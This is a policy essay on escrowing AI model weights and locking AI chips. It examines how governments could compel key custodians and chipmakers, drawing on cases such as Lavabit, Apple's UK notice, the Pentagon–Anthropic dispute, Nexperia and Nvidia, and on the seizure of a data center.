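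In May 2026 Kazakhstan offered to take Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Al Bayan's *"فاينانشال تايمز": كازاخستان تعرض استلام اليورانيوم الإيراني*. Iran had not then agreed to give it up. The IAEA estimates that the stockpile would be enough for several warheads after further enrichment. The existing store is not licensed for highly enriched uranium, so the plan would need a separate legal framework and new facilities. If the plan went ahead, it would be a harder test of Kazakhstan as a host than the fuel bank is, and a better analogy for escrowed weights, because outsiders would have a strong interest in the material.

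Estonia's data embassy is another model. Under an agreement signed with Luxembourg in 2017, Estonia keeps backup copies of important government databases on its own servers in a data center there. The agreement makes the premises inviolable, much like an embassy's, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. The servers and data are also exempt from search, requisition and seizure.

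This protects Estonia's data from Luxembourg. Estonia can still do whatever it likes with the data, which is right for a backup but a problem for an escrow. If the leader put a key share in its own data embassy abroad, it could still delete the share, so the share would count as the leader's in the arithmetic above. The protection would be more useful for a share that belonged to an international organization, because it would keep the host out without giving either bloc control.

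Such an organization could spread several shares among host countries, so that a host that broke into its vault would get only one. But the organization's director could order all the vaults to release or delete their shares, so spreading them would not protect against pressure on the director. Separate organizations would be safer, if the blocs could find enough that both trusted. Companies could also hold key shares, but a private custodian can come under pressure from several governments, as Euroclear, the Belgian securities depository holding frozen Russian assets, has.

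### Keeping the file and using the key

A surviving key is useless without a surviving copy of the encrypted weights. Preserving the weights is much easier than preserving the key, because the leader can hand out as many copies as it likes, even one to the group itself. A host state would then achieve nothing by destroying its copy. Each holder can check its copy periodically by computing the file's hash and comparing it with the published one. Splitting the file with Shamir's method would be a poor substitute for copying it, because every share would be as large as the weights.

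However, distributing the encrypted file widely makes it more important to protect the key. Once the group has the file, the leader can't take it back if some custodians turn out to be corrupt. Anyone who assembles three shares can open it at home, without raiding a data center. The leader may therefore want to keep the file with a few neutral custodians until year five, and accept some risk that they will lose it.

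The other limit is that splitting protects a key only until somebody uses it. In Shamir's company-check example, a machine combines three executives' shares into a temporary copy of the signing key, signs the check and destroys the copy. Anyone who has tampered with that machine can keep the key. If the custodians opened the escrow in a neutral country, its government might get the weights at the same moment as the group.

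Cryptographers can avoid putting the key together. In threshold encryption, each holder uses its share to compute a partial decryption, and any sufficiently large set of these partial results opens the message. Cini, Lai and Woo describe such a scheme in an abstract listed by the IACR (2025), and the Helios trustees worked in a similar way, except that the system needed all of them. Keeping the key apart is valuable when custodians use it repeatedly, for example to sign updates for AI chips every three months. The flexHEG approvers each have their own signing key, so there is no shared key to put together. Threshold encryption helps less with a file that opens only once, because the main secret is the model, and somebody ends up with a readable copy of it however the decryption works.

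An older idea was to keep the model itself divided even while people use it. In 2018 Martic and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* that each party hold some of the weights, so that the parties have to cooperate to train or run the model. They suggested this because the cryptographic methods then available for computing on hidden data were too slow for training large neural networks.

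The weakness of splitting a model's weights is that a party might retrain the missing part. Martic and colleagues called this the model completion problem. They measured how much training an attacker would need to restore the original performance, given the rest of the weights and either the full training data or a simulator of the environment. They tested image classifiers and game-playing agents. Completion was harder for the agents, and its difficulty depended more on the type and location of the missing weights than on their number. They concluded that splitting might be feasible where training is very expensive.

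That is weaker protection than Shamir's scheme, in which two of three required shares reveal nothing. A state with a large part of the model and many chips might have enough computing power to recover the rest, and the experiments used models far smaller than those a government would put in escrow today. Splitting the model also gives every party a veto over every use, even long after the release date. Later proposals such as flexHEG keep the model whole and let only approved chips decrypt it, which removes those vetoes but makes the parties depend on whoever signs the chips' firmware.

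## Orders to the companies that hold keys or model weights

Whether a split key can withstand a state depends partly on how much pressure governments can put on the companies that keep the shares. In the running example, companies would probably hold some of the shares, and the company that trained the leader's model has the weights anyway. Three disputes are useful evidence. In 2013 an American court ordered the email provider Lavabit to hand over its encryption keys. In 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to keep its customers' online backups readable. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over how the military could use Anthropic's model.

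No order reported in these disputes required a company to hand over model weights, but the disputes resemble escrow because a company controls a lock and a government wants it open. They suggest a working rule that a state can compel a custodian to do whatever the custodian is able to do, so a lock holds better if its custodian cannot open it. Governments have ways around this rule, as in Apple's case.

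### One set of keys for 400,000 users

On 28 June 2013 a judge ordered Lavabit to help the FBI record the metadata of one customer's emails, such as the addresses and times but not the contents. *In re* (Agee, 2014), the appeals court's later opinion, recounts that Lavabit's founder, Ladar Levison, led agents to believe that he could decrypt the data but did not want to defeat his own system. After a hearing in July he let the FBI install its recording device, but the device could not identify the customer's data because Lavabit encrypted its traffic. The government had meanwhile obtained a warrant for Lavabit's private keys.

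Lavabit used the same five pairs of keys for all of its roughly 400,000 users, so giving up the keys to expose one customer would expose everyone else. Levison offered to collect the customer's data himself for $2,000, but would deliver it only after 60 days or when his schedule allowed. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and had no way to check his work. The trial judge found it reasonable that agents would not collect other customers' data, even though the keys would let them, and ordered Levison to hand over the keys by 2 August.

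Levison responded with a largely illegible 11-page printout in 4-point type. On 5 August the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until he produced the keys properly. He did so two days later and then closed the service. According to *In Re*, a summary by the ACLU of Virginia, a civil liberties group that supported Lavabit in court, he believed the service could no longer present itself as secure after giving up its keys.

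The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in April 2014 without deciding whether American law lets the government demand such keys. Levison had made his objection in a single sentence at the first hearing, and Agee held that it was too vague to preserve the argument for appeal. The case is therefore mainly evidence of how quickly a fine can make a small company comply.

A custodian with the whole escrow key would be in Levison's position, but closing down would achieve less. Closing Lavabit protected the emails its customers would otherwise have sent later. Once an escrow custodian has given up the key, anyone with a copy of the encrypted file can open it, whether or not the custodian stays in business. To prevent that, the custodian would have to destroy the key before handing it over, and then the group would never get the model.

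### An order to redesign the lock

Apple's strongest protection for online backups is an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection. When a customer turns it on, only the customer holds the keys, so Apple has nothing readable to give the police. Under the standard settings, Apple keeps the keys and can respond to valid legal requests, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*.

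British law lets the government order changes to a service's design. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can serve a company with a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group challenging these notices in court, describes them as secret orders to change a service so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers on it. A notice does not itself give access to customers' data. The police and intelligence agencies still need warrants aimed at particular people, organizations or premises, or at several targets within a single investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*.

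The Home Office imposed the first order in January 2025 and refused to confirm that it existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, therefore drew up "assumed facts" so that it could hear the case in public. On those assumptions, Apple had to maintain the ability to disclose data from its cloud backups, and to remove encryption where practicable, for iCloud customers worldwide. The assumed facts are not findings about what the order said.

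Apple says it has never built a backdoor into any of its products and never will. In February 2025 it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British customers, but kept it everywhere else. This let Apple avoid breaking encryption that it had told customers even it could not break. The government still got much of what it wanted, because Apple can open the backups of British customers who would otherwise have turned on the feature.

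The Trump administration objected to the worldwide demand for months, according to Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges now hearing the case. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. The *Financial Times* then reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September, which reportedly covers only British users. Apple began a new challenge in July 2026, and both sides expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Until then, the notice remains in force and British customers cannot use the feature, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

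### Orders that nobody may mention

Press Gazette notes that companies must by law keep these notices secret. The Record pointed out that Apple could not legally have named a notice as its reason for withdrawing its feature. The Home Office asked the tribunal not to list the first hearing. The judges refused, and in April 2025 they revealed that Apple had brought the case.

No notice was officially confirmed until November 2026, almost two years after the first notice. According to Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, the tribunal held that the government had failed to show that confirmation would damage national security. The judges inferred that the government had authorized officials to brief the press and so had already departed from its own policy of silence. The ruling did not reveal the details of the notice.

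Secrecy would probably be more dangerous in an escrow than it was for Apple's customers, who could at least see that a feature was gone. Outsiders could not tell if a custodian had copied its key share for a government. A government could collect three of five shares over several months, with each custodian under orders to say nothing, while the leader and the group still believed that the file was safe.

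Every custodian could publish a signed statement each month that it has received no order, and stop when one arrives, so that a missing statement would serve as a warning. But a court might treat the silence as a forbidden disclosure, or order the custodian to keep signing. Replacing the shares at intervals, as Shamir proposed, would make old copies useless unless the secret order also covered the replacements. A better safeguard is for the custodian never to have its share in readable form, because a secret order then couldn't make it produce a readable copy.

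### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

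In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government had also threatened to force the company to drop its restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president wide powers over private industry for national defense.

The department relied on two legal bases for its designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found one designation unlawful. She wrote that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain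 Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorized. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law did not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. Anthropic says it is considering further review.

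The surviving designation lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. As the press describes them, neither designation required Anthropic to hand over Claude's weights or retrain the model. The reported rulings do not concern an order under the Defense Production Act.

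A 2023 executive order from an earlier US administration used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Requiring a company to report on a model is a much smaller demand than requiring it to hand the model over. The courts have not settled in these cases whether the US government could force a company to release its weights.

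The Anthropic dispute is also weak evidence of how a government would treat an escrow custodian, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, while a government that wants one particular file has no other source. The Cairo Review predicts that states will become less willing to accept a supplier's veto once a model is strategically indispensable, which seems likely.

The majority's reasoning also applies to the beneficiary of an escrow. The department worried that a supplier could change a model the department relied on. If the leader's companies could still alter the model or the chips after delivery, the group in the running example would have the same worry and might reasonably refuse to rely on either.

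### Locks that custodians cannot open

Lavabit was able to unlock its system and did so within six weeks. Apple could not unlock its customers' most protected backups, and the case is still in court almost two years after the first notice. This difference fits the working rule, but Apple is also one of the richest companies in the world and had the American government's support. A small company with equally good encryption might have given in quickly or closed.

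An escrow custodian could keep its key share in a sealed device that the custodian cannot read and that releases the share only on the agreed date. If a government ordered the custodian to hand over the share, it would get a device that government engineers still had to open. The government could also order the device's maker to weaken its security, much as the FBI tried to make Apple do with a locked iPhone in 2016.

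This protects only against early opening. A government that wants to prevent delivery can order a custodian to withhold its share, and the custodian can comply by doing nothing. The custodian could resist such an order only if it were unable to withhold the share, which is much harder to arrange. The device could send out its share automatically in year five, but somebody could unplug it first. A release date already in the firmware of chips on the group's soil comes closer to making delivery impossible to block, because no company has to act on the day. For key shares, the main defense is still to spread them over several countries.

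A 2026 episode suggests how easily a government can interrupt access to a model without seizing its weights. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5 model. The Cairo Review reports that the US government then directed a temporary restriction on access because it believed it knew of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The government gave no evidence or details. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. An order to postpone an escrowed release for safety reasons could look much the same, and the group would struggle to tell a genuine concern from a pretext.

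When a custodian truthfully says it cannot comply, a government can still order it to change the design, as Britain did with Apple. That works well against a service that keeps running, because the company can weaken the protection for everything its customers store from then on. It works much less well against a file that the leader has already encrypted and whose key is in pieces abroad, because no later order to the leader's own company can weaken that encryption. Chips are more like Apple's service, since each firmware renewal gives a government another chance to demand a different version.

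A state can instead forbid the escrow design in advance. It could prohibit its companies from holding keys that they cannot produce on demand, or from sending encrypted weights abroad. To be fully effective, such a law would have to be in force before the weights are locked. Afterwards, the state could punish the people who took part, but that would not decrypt the weights. The leader therefore has a reason to set up the whole escrow quickly, and the group has a reason not to rely on any part that is not yet in place.

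Governments can also punish refusal, which is most useful when a custodian can comply but does not want to. Lavabit's penalty would have been about $1.8 million over a year. That was plainly enough to make Levison comply, but a large AI company could easily pay it. The threat to Anthropic was losing business with the military and its contractors.

Some of the strongest pressure may come without an order. The Cairo Review points out that American AI companies need government support for chips, power and permits. It adds that Beijing has less need to seize a company formally because it has many other ways to apply pressure, such as security reviews and control over computing capacity. A custodian that depends on a government in this way might cooperate after a phone call, leaving the other parties with no order to challenge in court.

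### Reach by nationality

A government can sometimes reach a share that is held abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, if the government has a valid warrant or similar order, communications and cloud-storage providers under American jurisdiction must produce customers' data that they possess or control, even if the servers are in another country. The Act most clearly covers American companies, but it may also cover a foreign company that does enough business in the United States.

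Suppose five custodians in five countries hold one share each, and any three shares restore the key. One custodian is in the United States, and two of the others keep their shares on servers rented from American cloud companies. Through the custodian on its territory, the United States can obtain one share. If it can also compel the cloud companies to hand over the other two, it can restore the key without a raid or the cooperation of any foreign government.

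The two foreign custodians could prevent this by encrypting their shares before storing them and keeping the extra keys. The Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt what it stores, so the cloud companies could hand over only encrypted copies. But the United States might use sanctions to stop American companies from serving a custodian. That would block delivery of a share if the rented server held the only copy.

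The Act covers data that providers hold for customers, so it is of little help to a government that wants a developer's own copy of its weights. This limit hardly matters to the leader's government, because the company that trained the model is probably on its territory and the government's objection to the escrow would be about delivery.

A third way for a government to reach a company is through the company's business in its country. Apple is American, but its British business gave Britain a hold on it, and on the tribunal's assumed facts Britain claimed power over the data of Apple's customers everywhere. A designer therefore has to count the shares that each government can reach through territory, company control or market access. Several governments may be able to reach the same share, so the totals may add up to more than the number of shares.

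A custodian subject to more than one state's jurisdiction may also receive conflicting orders. The US CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a judge to cancel a demand when complying would risk breaking foreign law, but only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. In other cases, an American judge can weigh the foreign law against American interests and still enforce the demand.

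Apple's response to the British order hints at what companies do when two governments want different things. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter from two members of the US Congress seeking more information about the order. According to the letter, Apple asked the British government for permission to discuss the matter with the American government. The British government allowed it to brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but explicitly forbade it to discuss the issue in further detail with Congress. If the letter is right, a foreign government limited what an American company could tell its own legislature.

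Companies in that position will presumably obey the government that can hurt them most. The safest corporate custodian would have its staff, property and customers in one neutral country and would not rent servers from foreign companies. Few firms that are good at guarding secrets fit that description. An international organization with immunity from its host's courts may be easier to find.

### When governments back down

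Governments did not get everything they wanted from these companies. Britain reportedly gave up its claim on data outside the country after the order leaked and the Trump administration objected. A British tribunal also twice refused to let the government keep basic facts about the case secret. In the United States, Lin's ruling against one of the two designations is still in effect.

In each dispute, though, the government kept an important part of what it wanted. Britain issued a narrower notice, and the Pentagon kept its second designation after losing the first. The British rulings so far have been about secrecy, and the tribunal has not yet decided whether the order to Apple is lawful. American pressure probably did more than the judges to get the worldwide demand withdrawn. The leader in the running example would be much harder to pressure than Britain was, since we assume it is well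 ahead of everyone else in AI.

Courts are also slow. A late ruling can cancel an order to withhold a key share, but it can't undo a disclosure. An escrow agreement could require custodians to challenge any order in court and ask the judge to suspend it before they hand anything over. This requirement would bind custodians only as far as local law allows. Levison's experience suggests they should have their legal arguments ready before the first hearing.

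Leaving is the only response a company can carry out by itself. Levison closed his service, and Apple withdrew a feature from one country. Both could do so because customers could find another email provider or keep their backups elsewhere. But a custodian that resigns in protest may take with it a share that nobody can replace, so the escrow agreement has to settle beforehand who receives that share and whether the custodian may destroy it when a government demands it.

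## Orders to chipmakers to sign new firmware

An order to a custodian yields only the key shares that custodian holds, but an order to a chipmaker can affect every chip of a given type. A chip accepts any firmware with a valid signature, and a signature made under a court order looks the same as one made freely. If the chipmaker signs all its firmware with one key, a state only has to compel the use of that key.

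The order's effect depends on who has the chips. Removing a restriction is easy, because the owner wants the new firmware. If the leader in the running example had also accepted limits on its own chips, its government could order the chipmaker to sign firmware without those limits and install it the same day. Imposing a restriction on the group's chips is harder, because the group would refuse an update that disabled them. But if the old firmware is about to expire, the group has to accept whatever the chipmaker signs or let the chips stop working.

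The chipmaker may also hold a key for remote attestation, in which the manufacturer usually vouches that a chip's signature comes from a genuine chip. If a government forced it to vouch for a fake chip, such as a program on an ordinary computer, that program could receive weights that only approved chips are supposed to decrypt. The weights would then leak without any change to a real chip.

The flexHEG design removes the single key by requiring several states to sign each update, so an order to one signer produces only one of the needed signatures. This requirement must cover every layer of the firmware to work. A chipmaker that could still sign the chip's startup code by itself, or that kept a key for switching off the checks during repairs, would be as exposed to government orders as before. The factory also installs the list of approved signers, so a government could try to tamper with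 the list before the chip leaves the factory.

### Apple and the FBI

The closest precedent for a compelled signature concerns a locked iPhone. In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone but could not unlock it. The phone made users wait longer after repeated wrong passcodes and might erase its data after ten. The FBI could not replace the software that enforced these limits, because the phone ran only software that Apple had signed.

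On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to write and sign a special version of its software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The software had to turn off the phone's automatic erasure and the delays between passcode guesses, and let agents submit passcodes electronically. It also had to contain the phone's unique identifier so that it would run on no other device. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI sent in guesses remotely.

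Pym relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that help them exercise their jurisdiction. In 1977 the Supreme Court had upheld an order under the Act that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. Apple replied that such help was very different from making a company create a product it did not want to exist. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never given courts the power to order this, and that forcing it to write and sign code was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Apple also worried that many other prosecutors would ask for the same help with phones in their cases.

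The government answered that it could ask for Apple's source code and signing key instead, and cited the Lavabit decision. It said it had not asked for them because it thought Apple would like that even less. This was the bigger threat because anyone with the source code and the key could have made software for any iPhone, while Apple's version would have run on only one phone.

On 29 February James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused a similar request in a drug case, even though the government was asking for less than in California. The phone ran older software, and Apple could extract some of its data without writing new software. Orenstein held that the All Writs Act could not supply a power that Congress had considered and chosen not to grant.

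No appeals court settled the disagreement. A day before the California hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. The method worked, and the government dropped the case a week later. In April it also gave up its challenge to Orenstein's ruling, after someone provided the passcode to the phone in that case. It is therefore still unclear whether an American court can compel a signature under the 1789 Act. The California case also shows that a lock can fail without the manufacturer's help.

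Confining the software to one device protects phone users, but it protects escrow less well. If a chip holds the weights in readable form, firmware that runs only on that chip is enough to extract them.

American law on this question seems to have changed little since. In 2016, Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have required companies to make encrypted data readable on a court's order, but it never became law. Other countries have been more explicit. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, which became law in November 2016, contains the power the government later used to issue its notice to Apple. A 2018 Australian law lets the government order companies to build new capabilities, but not to introduce a systemic weakness. An order to sign firmware for one suspect's device might fall within that limit, but an order covering every chip of a type probably would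 not.

A government that wants to block delivery of new firmware has an easier task than the FBI had, because it doesn't need anyone to write code. It could treat firmware as a controlled export and forbid the chipmaker from sending signed updates abroad.

### Nexperia's two halves

A government can also change who runs the chipmaker. Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes basic components such as diodes and transistors, mostly for cars and electronics. The dispute over Nexperia shows how far a host state can take control of a chip company and how another state can retaliate, although it did not involve firmware.

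In June 2025 American officials warned the Netherlands that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if Zhang Xuezheng stayed as chief executive, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). On 30 September the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance shortcomings that put Europe at risk of losing crucial technology. Invoking the Act allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the order as a one-year freeze on changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, activities and staff. Normal production could continue.

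The Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes, then went further. Zhang's fellow directors had brought the case, according to *Government intervention* by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. In October the judges suspended him, appointed a temporary director with the decisive vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The government said it had no part in this. *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court's summary of a later ruling, says that Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes.

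Within two weeks of the minister's order, Wingtech owned a company it could no longer direct. If Nexperia had made locked AI chips, its new managers could presumably have decided which firmware it signed. The minister had a narrower power to block decisions. That power could stop a company from signing an update, but it is less clear that it could make the company write a new one. Blocking would be enough for a state that only wants to prevent delivery.

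China quickly responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October, according to Just Auto. Nexperia relied on its Chinese plants for much of the work of turning silicon wafers into finished components. Honda was among the carmakers that had to stop making some models, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, which the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes as a constructive step after good talks with Beijing. The court's measures stayed in force.

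By then the company had split. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to its Chinese factory and accused the Chinese units of refusing to pay for them and opening unauthorized bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. Nexperia (2026) says it has had no control over those units since October 2025. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year, including a large goodwill write-down, although its revenue fell by only about 1%.

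More than a year after the minister's order, the two countries' courts are still issuing conflicting orders. In August 2026 a court in the Chinese city of Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. On 11 November the Dutch Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from a Chinese lawsuit and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says it could be fined up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials the Dutch court appointed are looking for outside investors but say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake.

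Each half of Nexperia is also replacing what it lost. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. John Chang, the head of Nexperia China, says his company now has a local supply chain from design to production, though it is still moving existing products to it, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026).

China's control of one stage of production probably helped persuade the Dutch minister to suspend his order after seven weeks, but it did not reinstate Zhang or restore Wingtech's votes. Dutch control did not extend to the factories in China.

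This kind of counter-pressure would be weaker against an order to sign firmware. A state that packages chips can keep new ones from leaving its factories, but chips already in use can be changed without a factory. The second state might deter the order by threatening the chipmaker's future production, but the threat would not undo the signature if the leader's government went ahead.

### Nvidia under suspicion from both sides

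On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. TRT World reports that it cited American AI experts as saying Nvidia's technology for both was mature. The regulator also pointed out that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which also quotes Nvidia's denial that anyone could access or control its chips remotely.

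Nvidia set out its position more fully in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in off-switch would help hackers, because anyone who found a way to use it could shut down systems including hospital scanners and air-traffic systems. Its historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a copy of the keys held in escrow for official use. Researchers found flaws that allowed tampering, and the government's access itself undermined users' confidence.

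Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since it wants to sell chips in China and the United States, but the Clipper chip is still a useful warning. Its escrow served only one government, so foreign buyers had no reason to want it. The locks in the running example would be public, and both sides would have agreed to them. However, a single key held by the chipmaker would recreate the weakness Nvidia describes, which is a reason to require several signatures.

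Nvidia's denial also covers only its chips as they are now. A manufacturer that can sign new firmware may be able to add a restriction later, if the hardware allows it. A Chinese buyer who believed the denial would still have to worry that the US government might order Nvidia to sign such firmware.

The Chip Security Act has made that worry more concrete. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By November it was part of the Senate's annual defense bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed in early December to include it in the final package.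 Congress still had to pass that package.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the version the House committee approved would also require the department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft. None of these accounts mentions an off-switch requirement.

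The bill as introduced did not prescribe a tracking method. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular proposal in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with its signed identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t to come back, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

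d ≤ ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer without stealing the chip's secret key or getting somebody to vouch for a false one.

Tracking a chip is much less intrusive than locking it, but once a chip has to prove where it is, a later update could make it stop working if it fails the check. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, though it had earlier defended software tools on the grounds that customers could choose whether to use them.

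A group receiving escrowed chips would therefore need to know what the leader's own laws required of the chipmaker, as well as the treaty's terms. Those laws could also stop the chips from arriving. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same package, would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### Chips that rivals build together

To overcome this suspicion, Aarne and Petrie first suggest publishing the design of the guard processor. Commercial security features are often hard to separate from a company's other products, and manufacturers hurry to get new chips to market. Aarne and Petrie think a patient, open process would produce safer ones, and they name open-source projects, such as OpenTitan, that might supply some of the parts. An open design would also show the group who can sign firmware and whether the chipmaker has its own key, but it would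 not stop a government from ordering keyholders to use their keys.

Publication may also fail to expose a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the NSA, the US electronic spy agency, deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that engineers from rival states design sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another. Joint design seems most valuable for the enclosure, because engineers have better methods for checking code than for checking physical defenses.

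If the rivals can't work together, they can fall back on two guards in series, one from each bloc, that lock the chip when they disagree. An order to one company can change only one guard if each guard accepts firmware only from its own bloc. This protects well against early opening, but either government can still stop the chips by ordering its own company to sign incompatible firmware, so the arrangement would do little for a group that feared non-delivery.

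The two guards would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted. Aarne and Petrie suggest several enclosures, one inside another, each from a different bloc. A cheaper option is for each bloc to make the enclosures for the other's chips, so that both have a reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have each bloc make the other's guards, because a hidden flaw in the licensing system might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. They hope that the added security would cost little compared with the AI chip, so that an increase in the extra cost from 5% to 10% would be bearable.

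To supervise the factories, Aarne and Petrie propose locking the production machines to the approved design, so that changing it would require permission from an international body. Each major bloc could keep an inspector on site. Finished guards would go to randomly chosen testing centers, and customers would receive random assortments of devices, so a state that had corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it.

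These measures would make a secret order to a factory hard to carry out, but a government could openly expel the inspectors and tell its companies to build the next generation of chips without guards. Other states could respond by refusing to supply the machines or materials that its factories still have to import. Nexperia's Chinese half claims to have rebuilt its missing supply chain in about a year, but it makes far simpler products. Replacing the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines would probably take much longer.

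That dependence might not restrain the leader, because its allies may control the crucial supplies. The Match Act, the third bill in the American package, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. A government with that much influence over suppliers could deny unguarded chips to others more easily than they could boycott it.

If the leader built a new generation of chips without guards, the group's locked chips would not change. The leader could unlock all of them in year five, as promised, after its new chips had made them obsolete. The agreement could instead promise the group a fixed share of the leader's computing power, but then inspectors would have to count the leader's chips, including those built without guards.

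## Seizing or destroying a data center

Orders to custodians and chipmakers work only if somebody carries them out, but a state can also take the hardware by force. Suppose that instead of shipping the extra chips to the group, the leader in the running example put all 10,000 of them in the neutral data center that stores the encrypted weights. The host state's police then take over the building.

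### What the host gains, and for how long

In year three the host would gain little. The chips will not run before year five, and the host can't read the file because the key shares are in other countries. It could immediately use only the building, with its cooling and power supply. That might still attract a host that has its own chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that securing power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States.

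By year six the chips are running the model for the group, so the host has more to seize. Suppose each chip needs a new operating licence every three months. The signers can stop renewing licences as soon as they hear of the seizure, but they cannot cancel those already on the chips. If all 10,000 chips renewed on the same day and the police arrived the next morning, the host would get almost 90 days of work from each chip, or about 900,000 chip-days. If the renewal dates were spread evenly over the three months, the average chip would have 45 days left, and the host would get about 450,000 chip-days whichever day it chose. One-week licences with staggered renewals would leave it only 35,000 chip-days, or three and a half days' use of the whole cluster.

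| Time since the seizure | If the lock holds | If the host can defeat the lock |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The building, its power supply and running chips | The same, and the weights once one device gives them up |
| Up to day 90 | Fewer running chips each day | Engineers free some chips while others still have licences |
| After day 90 | The building and 10,000 idle chips | As many chips as the engineers have freed |

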